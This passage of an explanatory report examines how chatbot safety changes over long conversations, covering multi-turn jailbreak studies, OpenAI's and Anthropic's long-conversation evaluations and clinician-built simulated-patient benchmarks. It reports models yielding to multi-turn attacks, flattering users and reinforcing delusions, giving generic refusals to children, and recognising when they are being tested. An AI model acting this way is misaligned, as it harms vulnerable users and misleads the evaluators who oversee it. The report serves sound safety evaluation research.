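| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

All three Amazon Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15. This is more likely because Cisco used different prompts in the two settings than because long conversations make the models safer. An attacker with several messages can always begin with the best single prompt, so extra messages cannot reduce what a competent attacker can achieve. Cisco built its prompt collections partly from attacks with high success rates, and the single-turn failures were concentrated in a few prompt types. If the Nova models are especially weak against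 some of those types, the single-turn test would be unusually hard for them.

The same problem affects the increases. GPT-5.4's rise from 3% to 25% combines the effects of a longer conversation and different requests. Cisco's comparison of Grok with reasoning mode on and off is more informative because it used the same attacks. Reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the multi-turn rate by about half. A user may not know which setting a product uses.

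Cisco calculated its success rate per attack and averaged 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them. Cisco sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that models need further protection. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but independent researchers would need the prompts and transcripts to confirm them.

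### One goal in one message or several

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* by using the same harmful objectives in single-turn and multi-turn tests. They use "harm amplification" to mean that a chatbot helps someone do damage they couldn't manage alone, or do damage on a much larger scale. In the single-turn version, the tester presents the whole objective at once, while in the multi-turn version a simulated user works towards it over a conversation planned in about four steps.

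The harm score rose from 10% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1% to 42% for Qwen3-4B, both small open-weight models, and from 0% to 14.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. These percentages match whole numbers of the 132 harmful scenarios in the test set, so GPT-5-mini apparently went from no failures to 19. A developer who ran only the single-turn test would have seen a harm score of 0% for GPT-5-mini.

The researchers chose objectives that naturally divide into at least three stages, which favours cases where a conversation makes a difference. A request that states the whole objective also reveals the user's intent at once. The gap is therefore better evidence of how well a model recognises a harmful aim as it emerges than of whether its safeguards weaken over a long exchange.

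Guo and colleagues also built a separate monitor that follows the conversation and advises the chatbot when to ask about the user's purpose, steer towards a safer answer or refuse. They trained it to give no advice when the user's goal was legitimate, and report that it substantially reduced harm while keeping over-refusal low. Salmani and Lewis also recommend safeguards that add up risk across turns.

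### Simulated children

A reply that passes a misuse test may still be unsafe for a child. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on simulated conversations in which another language model played a child aged 7 to 11 and asked five questions. A judge scored every reply from 1 to 5 on its content, whether a child could understand it, its kindness, and whether it set sensible limits or sent the child to a suitable adult.

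Quality often declined over the five replies. It fell most steeply in smaller or older open-weight models and stayed fairly steady in the three commercial ones (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Telling the model that it was talking to a child improved its answers but did not significantly change how fast they got worse.

The decline came mainly from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, with no general increase in harmful content. Salmani and Lewis's measure might show no decline in such a conversation.

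The largest drop from the first reply to the worst of the next four was 0.96 points. Ordinary variation would produce some drop on this measure even in a model that was not getting worse, so the trend across all five replies is a better guide. Three people rated 100 of the simulated child's questions and found 70% clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all. Arif and colleagues have not compared the judge's scores directly with expert ratings, and five questions are fewer than a child who uses a chatbot every afternoon would ask.

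### Conversations in which the chatbot improves

A long conversation also gives a chatbot more evidence that something is wrong. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 widely used models in late 2025. The invented user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Four trained psychology students rated how each model understood the situation.

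Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 began treating it as a possible mental health problem between days 3 and 6, and soon did so consistently. Two versions of GPT-5.1 first did so on days 7 and 14 but became consistent only in the third or fourth week, and neither ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Six models, including GPT-4o, took until day 21 or later, and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did.

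If the test had ended on day 20, the six late models would have looked the same as the four that never noticed. But the script becomes more alarming as it goes on, so the improvement reflects clearer warning signs as well as a longer history. Each model went through the script only once, and its turning point might have come on a different day in another run.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) varied the conversation history given to five commercial models, testing them at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest and contrasts them with the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, newer models are not always safer. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed delusional behaviour more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, though the rate was much lower in GPT-5.4.

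### What is established for commercial chatbots

The best-supported finding for commercial models is that a safe first reply does not guarantee safe replies a few messages later. In Jamil and Schmitt's medication study, 61% of conversations that began with a safe reply later produced an unsafe one, and the rate ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations and then settled their disagreements. The automated judge matched their final labels 94% of the time and, if anything, missed some failures. This is firmer evidence than Salmani and Lewis have for their medical objective, although the conversations in the medication study had only three user messages each.

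They also found that, among conversations that started safely, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up question. A curve of safety against conversation length therefore applies only to the set of messages used in the test, and a different set could make the same model look much better or worse.

Much less is known about commercial chatbots under sustained attack. None of these studies tests one against a persistent attacker for close to 51 replies, and the longest tests of commercial models concern delusion and distress, where the user isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. It would therefore be wrong to quote 15–44% as the safe-response rate of ChatGPT or Claude in a long conversation. Commercial models might do better, as Cisco's low multi-turn rates for Claude suggest, but its conversations were short.

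Most of these tests also bypass the chat apps people use. Researchers usually reach commercial models through an API, an interface for software developers, which may lack the app's standing instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API and the chat app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and notes that researchers almost never test the apps themselves. Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that additional guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. This is plausible, but Cisco's test did not measure the reduction.

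The right length for a test conversation depends on whether developers are testing for misuse or for harm to users. For misuse, six to ten replies would have revealed most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, at a fraction of the cost of a 51-reply test. For harm to users, a test that short could miss both the model that takes three weeks to recognise a crisis and the one that becomes less protective after hundreds of messages.

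## How OpenAI and Anthropic now test long conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both test long conversations themselves, and most of what they have published about these tests concerns harm to users, especially suicide, self-harm and delusion. Conversations on these subjects are too rare for a developer to study by reading ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 750,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025. Yet only about one message in 2,000 shows any sign of suicidal thoughts, and a program that searches for those messages will also flag many harmless ones. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on especially difficult situations before deployment.

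### OpenAI's results of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and on 27 October it published a comparison of the updated model with the August version. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI keeps detailed guides to good and bad replies on three subjects: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance (attachment to the chatbot that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations).

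An automated judge used these guides to grade both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject. Clinicians separately compared the October version with the older GPT-4o on about 500 to 700 replies per subject.

| Subject | August version, compliant | October version, compliant | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
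| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, so the August version was bound to score badly. Some of its failures will have been due to chance, and a new version that was no better overall would have got some of those cases right. OpenAI also uses the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model should score well against them, and errors in the guides won't show up in the scores.

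The clinicians' comparison, which doesn't depend on the automated judge, shows a smaller gain. By the judge's count, failures on psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. Part of this difference comes from using GPT-4o as the older model. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so their verdicts are uncertain.

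OpenAI created a separate set of long conversations based on real situations, choosing cases in which a model was likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". According to the caption of its chart, users in these conversations ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and the October version's safety holds up better than the earlier version's as conversations get longer.

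OpenAI does not say in its text what counts as a long conversation, how many it ran, or whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. The last omission makes a large difference. If 5% of replies failed, independently of one another, only about 36% of conversations with twenty replies would have no failures.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives absolute scores for both versions in 13 categories of prohibited content, but no separate score for long conversations. On requests for self-harm instructions, the share of replies without prohibited content rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. The 95% figure for long conversations doesn't show that the model is safer in them than in short ones, because the two tests use different cases.

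OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard tests for future models. That promise may matter more than any of the scores, because the release process for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had left out emotional reliance. OpenAI made no similar promise in October about the long-conversation set.

### Safety summaries and tests across several chats

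In May 2026, OpenAI published results for requests that look ordinary on their own but are concerning in light of earlier messages. It had trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs within a conversation and used safety summaries to carry those signs into later conversations.

In the invented case of Tomas, a separate model trained for safety reasoning can write a note after Monday's chat about his despair. When he asks on Thursday for help with the message to his brother, ChatGPT can use the note to detect the possible risk in the request and ask him how he is. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, advised OpenAI on when to write such a note, how much of the earlier conversation to consider and how long the note should influence replies. OpenAI has not published the time limit.

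The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A user who gradually becomes delusional or dependent over several weeks could therefore have no summary unless there are also signs of acute danger. Psychosis and emotional reliance were nevertheless two of the three subjects in OpenAI's October tests. OpenAI may later try similar methods for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, where a user could spread a dangerous request over several chats.

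To test the updates, OpenAI built difficult conversations that imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the absolute rates before or after the updates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves a failure rate of 70%, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves a failure rate of 10%.

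The figures do limit how well the earlier version can have performed. A safe-response rate can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it must have started at 67% or less. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate must have started at 50% or less. Either way, the earlier version failed in at least a third of the difficult suicide and self-harm cases within one conversation. The same reasoning gives a failure rate of at least 28% across several conversations. These limits would not apply if OpenAI meant that unsafe responses fell by 50%, but its wording doesn't suggest that.

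The May cases were probably harder than those in October, when OpenAI reported 95% reliability, which would explain why the results appear to conflict. In May, the model had to connect an innocent-looking request with something the user had said much earlier. A model can very reliably refuse explicit requests and still miss that connection. OpenAI has not put the two tests on a common scale, so nobody outside the company can tell how much ChatGPT improved between October and May.

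The 39% gain across several conversations also combines the effects of two changes. OpenAI introduced the summaries and trained the model to use earlier context more carefully, but it doesn't report how much each contributed. If most of the gain came from training, OpenAI would have to preserve it each time it replaced the model, whereas a gain from the summaries might carry over more easily.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. With that accuracy score, some summaries may contain errors, which could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist as suicidal because of something a character said. Both scores cover only the summaries the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have. The test across several conversations would catch such omissions if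 the system had to decide when to write a summary, but not if the testers supplied one.

To check for excessive caution, OpenAI compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. That is reassuring for most people, but OpenAI reports no result for the harder case of someone who had a crisis last month and now asks an innocent question about the dose of a painkiller.

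### Anthropic's multi-turn tests

Anthropic includes long conversations in its pre-release safety evaluations. It uses its own models to grade Claude's replies, with some human review. The most detailed results are in its post on user wellbeing, which covers models released up to November 2025. For that post, Anthropic ran three tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm and published the share of appropriate responses in each.

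| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by 1.4 percentage points in the single-message test but by 30 points in the multi-turn test. A developer who had only the single-message result might reasonably treat the two models as equally safe, which is a strong reason to test conversations.

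The multi-turn test is also stricter, so its lower scores are weaker evidence that safety declines as conversations get longer. It checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. A reply that gives a frightened person a long list of helplines could count against the model even though it contains nothing dangerous. Anthropic doesn't break the score down, so the 14% of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 fell short may include both clumsy replies and harmful ones.

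Anthropic separately measures how often its models refuse harmless single messages on these subjects, such as questions about research into suicide prevention. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of them and Opus 4.1 refused none, so the high scores on risky messages don't come from refusing everything.

Anthropic does not give the number of turns or scenarios in the multi-turn test. It gives more detail about its tests for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. In these, one Claude model plays a user "across dozens of exchanges" with the model under test, another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both problems. These scores are also relative, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's percentages. But Anthropic has released a version of the tool, called Petri, that anyone can use to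 run such audits on models from different companies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists user wellbeing evaluations among its safety tests, along with new and harder tests of the model's safeguards. Harder tests were needed for some purposes because single-message scores near 99% leave almost no room to distinguish between models. By September, wellbeing was part of a standard set of evaluations that also covers prohibited uses and bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the results of that set as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. A newer model can be worse on some safety measures, so developers have to repeat the old tests to find out which ones.

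### Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong

The third test in the table starts partway through a conversation. Anthropic takes real conversations in which people expressed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles and has a newer model continue them. Users shared these conversations through the feedback button, and older Claude models wrote the earlier replies, some of them poor. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder for it to respond differently. Moore and colleagues used a similar design.

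Testing a model on real conversations that users shared through a feedback button gives testers a long, realistic history without simulating one. The test measures only whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes, not how often it would have made the same mistakes itself. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on this test and 86% on the ordinary multi-turn test, although Anthropic considers this one harder, so the two scores are best not compared directly. The sample also includes only conversations that users chose to share, and someone who has come to depend on the chatbot, or who is hiding the conversation from their family, may never share it.

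Anthropic ran the same kind of test for sycophancy, with very different results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. All three had looked far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 in the audits with a simulated user. A model that avoids flattering people when a conversation starts well may still go along with flattery that is already there.

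Those low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations, not ones selected for inappropriate replies, and some may have needed little correction. Anthropic still sees considerable room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's lead to training that encouraged the model to push back. Users sometimes found this excessive, and Anthropic had reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Optimising for this test alone could produce a chatbot that disagrees with users too often.

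Tests built on real conversations may become more valuable as models get better at recognising artificial ones. Real users' messages were not written for a test, while dozens of messages from a simulated user give a model many chances to notice something odd. In November 2026 Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Fable is available to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

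### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic has published two sets of advice on testing. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million grant programme for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. The second, a post of 13 November 2026, covers safety evaluations in general. Ryan lists three priorities from it: decide what to measure before testing, check automated judges against human judgement, and report statistical uncertainty.

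The November recommendations include an example of why a judge needs to see the whole conversation. A user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and asks a series of questions that are harmless individually but together, as Kumari recounts, amount to preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic advises using a simulated user, so that repeated runs can take different paths, and failing the whole conversation if one reply is inappropriate.

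Under that rule, a single mistake by the judge can fail a model. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of good replies as inappropriate, and its mistakes are independent, a model that gives 50 good replies in a conversation would still fail about 40% of the time. Judges may also pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though harmful information follows, and they can favour longer replies or models from their own developer. Replacing the judge with experts would not remove the problem, since OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they rated. For long conversations, it would help if a second reviewer checked the reply that caused a failure before the result counted.

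To balance this rule, Anthropic also recommends scoring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. A chatbot should decline to plan a cyberattack but still explain to a small business how to defend itself against one. Under Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, both errors count as failures, and testers should report severe and mild cases separately.

Kumari also distinguishes observational tests, which measure how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a particular change made a difference. Anthropic's rise from 56% to 86% is an observational result, since the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI's comparison of everyday chats with and without safety summaries is a causal test. To learn whether a new safeguard works, a developer has to hold everything else constant, and should test the safeguard on conversations that weren't used to design it.

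Anthropic's own published tests don't meet all of these standards. The wellbeing guidance warns against using an API to measure risk in a consumer chatbot, but Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, so the results don't show how well the product protects people. The guidance also criticises tests in which a model grades itself or a related model. Anthropic does something similar when it uses its own models to grade Claude. Human review makes this less risky, but the wellbeing post doesn't report how often the human reviewers agreed with the grading model.

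Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn evaluations and 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. With 100 scenarios, a score of 86% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to establish that Opus 4.5 was better than Opus 4.1, but it would leave some doubt about whether it was better than Sonnet 4.5, which scored eight points lower.

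### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | "Long", with no number of turns in the text | Dozens of exchanges for sycophancy; no number for suicide and self-harm |
| Several sessions | Results published in May 2026 | The tests in the wellbeing post each cover one conversation |
| Use of real conversations | Test cases based on real situations | New models continue conversations that users shared |
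| Long-conversation results | Over 95% reliability in 2025; only relative gains in 2026 | Absolute scores for suicide and self-harm; relative scores for sycophancy |
| Check for excessive caution | User preference in everyday chats | Refusals of harmless messages; also part of the multi-turn grade |

OpenAI goes further in testing what happens after a user closes one chat and opens another. Tomas's Thursday request would be a fair case for OpenAI's May 2026 tests, but it would fall outside the single-conversation tests in Anthropic's wellbeing post. Anthropic's disclosures are more useful to a reader because they include absolute scores, 56% and 86%, which show how often the model still fails. Neither company's results show whether the safeguards hold for 200 messages.

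Outsiders have done little to check these tests. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies worked with OpenAI, which chose what to publish. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's models, but those models had already been released. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

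Outside organisations test some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi discusses METR's work on how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research, and notes that METR tested an early version that differed from the released one. That work addresses a serious risk, but it can't replace testing how Claude treats a suicidal user two hours into a conversation.

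Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, reviewed Claude as a consumer product in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It rated the overall risk as moderate and paid particular attention to teenagers who might use Claude despite the age limit. Parents could use the review as a warning, but it could not delay a release because Claude was already on the market.

According to Kumari, Google DeepMind combines automated safety evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, and its documentation for Gemini models reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. That description is too general to compare with the tests above. Outside studies give a better idea of how other developers' models behave over several messages. Jamil and Schmitt's medication study, for example, included models from Google and xAI.

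## Psychiatrists' proposal to test chatbots with simulated patients

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how to test long conversations and which results to publish. Allen Frances, a professor emeritus of psychiatry at Duke University, has argued in a series of articles with various co-authors that such testing should be a condition of release. In *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he and the computer scientist Pennington wrote that OpenAI launched the chatbot without the "extensive stress and field testing necessary to ensure a safe public distribution".

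### Drug approval as a model

Frances and Ramos set out the demand for testing before release most fully in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), where "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment. Their model is the US system for approving medicines, which requires laboratory research, randomised trials, expert review and continued monitoring once a drug is on sale. They want chatbots to undergo rigorous stress testing before release, followed by continuous monitoring and public reports of adverse effects. They also want screening to filter out the people most at risk from a chatbot that agrees with them, such as those with psychosis or suicidal thoughts. In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances and two other psychiatrists added that developers should test a new chatbot for efficacy as well as safety.

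Frances and Ramos gathered their evidence from academic databases and news reports, and they call it anecdotal. In one informal test they describe, a psychiatrist posing as a desperate 14-year-old boy talked to ten chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself. Cases like this show that such failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a pill stays the same throughout its trial, whereas OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks. Frances and Ramos complain that the existing optional federal route for certifying chatbots takes so long that products are obsolete by the time they pass. None of the three articles specifies how many conversations a stress test should include or what result would be good enough. An automated test that developers can repeat on every version would suit chatbots better, and Frances endorsed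 a plan for one in February 2026.

### The proposal by Monperrus and Stenqvist

In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, and Stenqvist, a software engineer. They argue that a chatbot can avoid every banned phrase and still harm someone by confirming a paranoid belief or taking the place of other people. If a user says that nobody cares about him, a good therapist acknowledges the feeling but questions the thought. A chatbot that affirms both may leave him more isolated, especially if it does so dozens of times.

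The psychiatrists' test would use simulated patients built from clinical descriptions of psychosis, suicide risk, eating disorders and social isolation. Each patient would talk to the chatbot for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges, becoming more distressed, attached or insistent. Statistical models would then score the chatbot using scoring guides designed by clinicians. The guides would cover whether the chatbot calms or deepens distress, whether it challenges or confirms distorted beliefs, whether it keeps suitable boundaries, and whether it encourages the person to seek human help or becomes a substitute for it.

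A conversation of 100 exchanges has 200 messages, which is longer than any test OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have run for suicide risk. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe OpenAI's October 2025 test as 40 turns long and infer that Anthropic's had 15. Monperrus and Stenqvist were therefore wrong that AI safety teams don't examine drift over many exchanges, but right that nobody had published results for conversations as long as the ones they propose.

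At the time of the interview, they had not validated the method with clinicians and were still looking for a clinical co-founder and for psychiatrists in Stockholm to work with. They planned to ask practitioners whether the patients seemed realistic and whether the rubrics caught what a clinician would catch. They also planned to score documented cases of harm, compare the scores with the verdicts of pairs of clinicians, and try to write chatbot replies that score higher than they should.

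Monperrus and Stenqvist hope to sell the test to AI companies and to publish evaluations of widely used chatbots. Those aims could conflict, since a company may not want to pay a tester that publicises its failures. Frances called the approach the most promising he had seen, but said it was far too early to know whether it was feasible.

### Three tests already in use

Other groups have built similar but shorter tests. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, which tests whether chatbots reinforce delusions. Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, runs a similar test with a gullible simulated user, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows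 which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

| | VERA-MH | psychosis-bench | Spiral-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the user | A language model given one of 100 personas | Nobody; the messages are a fixed script | The model Kimi-K2, as a trusting "seeker" |
| Size | 200 conversations of up to 30 turns | 16 scripts of 12 user messages | 30 conversations of 20 turns |
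| Models tested | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and others | Eight models from 2025 | GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and others |
| Unit scored | The whole conversation, on five dimensions | Individual replies from the fourth onwards | Replies, on several kinds of behaviour |

VERA-MH's conversations often end before the limit of 30 turns. Belli and colleagues told the simulated users to leave if they felt they would get nothing more from the chatbot, and many quit in apparent frustration. If the message counts in the paper come from runs of the recommended size, the chatbots averaged only 10 to 13 replies per conversation.

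In psychosis-bench, each script starts with loneliness or curiosity and ends with a request for help in acting on a delusion. The scripts come in pairs, one in which the user states his beliefs and intentions openly and one in which he hides them behind requests that look harmless. The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each reply from 0 to 2 on how far it confirms the delusion and on how far it helps with the harmful plan. It also records whether the reply suggests professional or social support.

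Across all eight models, the average score for confirming delusions was 0.91. The models suggested support in 37% of the replies where the judge looked for it, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did so. Out of a possible six suggestions of support per conversation, the models made an average of 2.89 when the user was open about his intentions and 1.55 when he hid them. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on every measure and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst.

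Spiral-Bench scores also varied widely between models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 with the same simulated user, Kimi-K2, and two research assistants graded every turn. Results differed greatly between the API and the chat app. In the app, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Results for the same API model also changed over two months, so an accurate score may soon be out of date.

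### Scoring one conversation

Suppose a language model plays a patient like Tomas, whose persona has a medium risk of suicide and a tendency to reveal little. He talks about his lost job, and around his tenth message he remarks that everyone would manage better without him. VERA-MH might score the rest of the conversation like this:

| Dimension | What the chatbot did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detects Potential Risk | Picked up the remark and said it was worried | Best Practice |
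| Confirms Risk | Never asked whether he was safe or thinking of suicide | High Potential for Harm |
| Guides to Human Care | Encouraged him to see a doctor and gave a crisis line, but buried it in a list of nine organisations | Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm |
| Supportive Conversation | Was warm and responded to what he said | Best Practice |
| Follows AI Boundaries | Never reminded him that it was an AI | Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm |

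The judge assigns these ratings by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failures in each dimension. The first "yes" settles the rating, and the judge moves on to the next dimension. A developer can therefore see which question the chatbot failed on. For each dimension, the final report gives the share of conversations that received each rating, excluding those in which the dimension was not relevant.

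The ratings don't show when the chatbot went wrong, because they apply to the whole conversation. Psychosis-bench rates individual replies instead. A longer conversation can also improve some ratings, since it gives the chatbot more chances to ask Tomas the question it missed.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of VERA-MH using 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The most common serious failure was failing to ask the questions needed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. According to the automated judge, this happened in half of the conversations, while the chatbots gave information about methods in two. A filter for dangerous content would have caught only those two, which supports Monperrus and Stenqvist's view that much of the danger lies outside what such filters can detect.

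### Whether simulated patients behave like real ones

Early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their own state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions so that the users would write more naturally. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the users an average of 3.43 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as someone with mental health concerns, but 2.89 for how they communicated. Raters commented on how often the users repeated themselves.

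A more serious problem is that the simulated users did not follow their personas closely. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when they differed, the clinicians' rating was nearly always lower. Ratings of how openly users disclosed that risk matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three levels.

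This matters because people who reveal little are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. Morrin and colleagues, writing as clinicians and researchers, note that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. If a simulated user who should be guarded keeps volunteering his feelings, the test is easier than it appears. Bentley and colleagues have since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to reduce repetition, but have not repeated the realism ratings. The memory wouldn't necessarily make the users more guarded.

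Fixed scripts avoid this problem because a clinician can write exactly what the patient says. They also make comparison fairer, since every model receives the same messages. But because a script stays the same whatever the chatbot replies, it can measure only how the chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, not whether a better reply would have changed the patient's course.

The choice of simulated patient can also change how well a model does. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the eight models in psychosis-bench, yet *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that it did poorly on Spiral-Bench and well with a different set of personas. The author suggests that Claude is vulnerable to the kind of user Spiral-Bench simulates. Differences in scoring may also contribute. A developer that relied on only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion.

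One remedy is to simulate a wider range of patients. VERA-MH expanded from ten personas to 100, although they mainly reflect life in the United States and the test exists only in English. The version that clinicians checked had no personas under 18. Morrin and colleagues describe another system, SIM-VAIL, that combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user may want from the chatbot, such as agreement or help with something risky. Each of the resulting 30 scenarios lasts at most ten turns. More variety makes testers less likely to miss a weakness, but it doesn't make each simulated patient more realistic.

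### Whether automated judges agree with clinicians

An automated judge can only be as reliable as the human verdicts used to check it. Six clinicians took part in Bentley and colleagues' study, with three rating each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and they treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable agreement. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, meaning they disagreed about 23% as often as they would have by chance. Four automated judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority verdict.

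That is a good result for a difficult subject, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric. The researchers also work for the company and own shares in it. They acknowledge that clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

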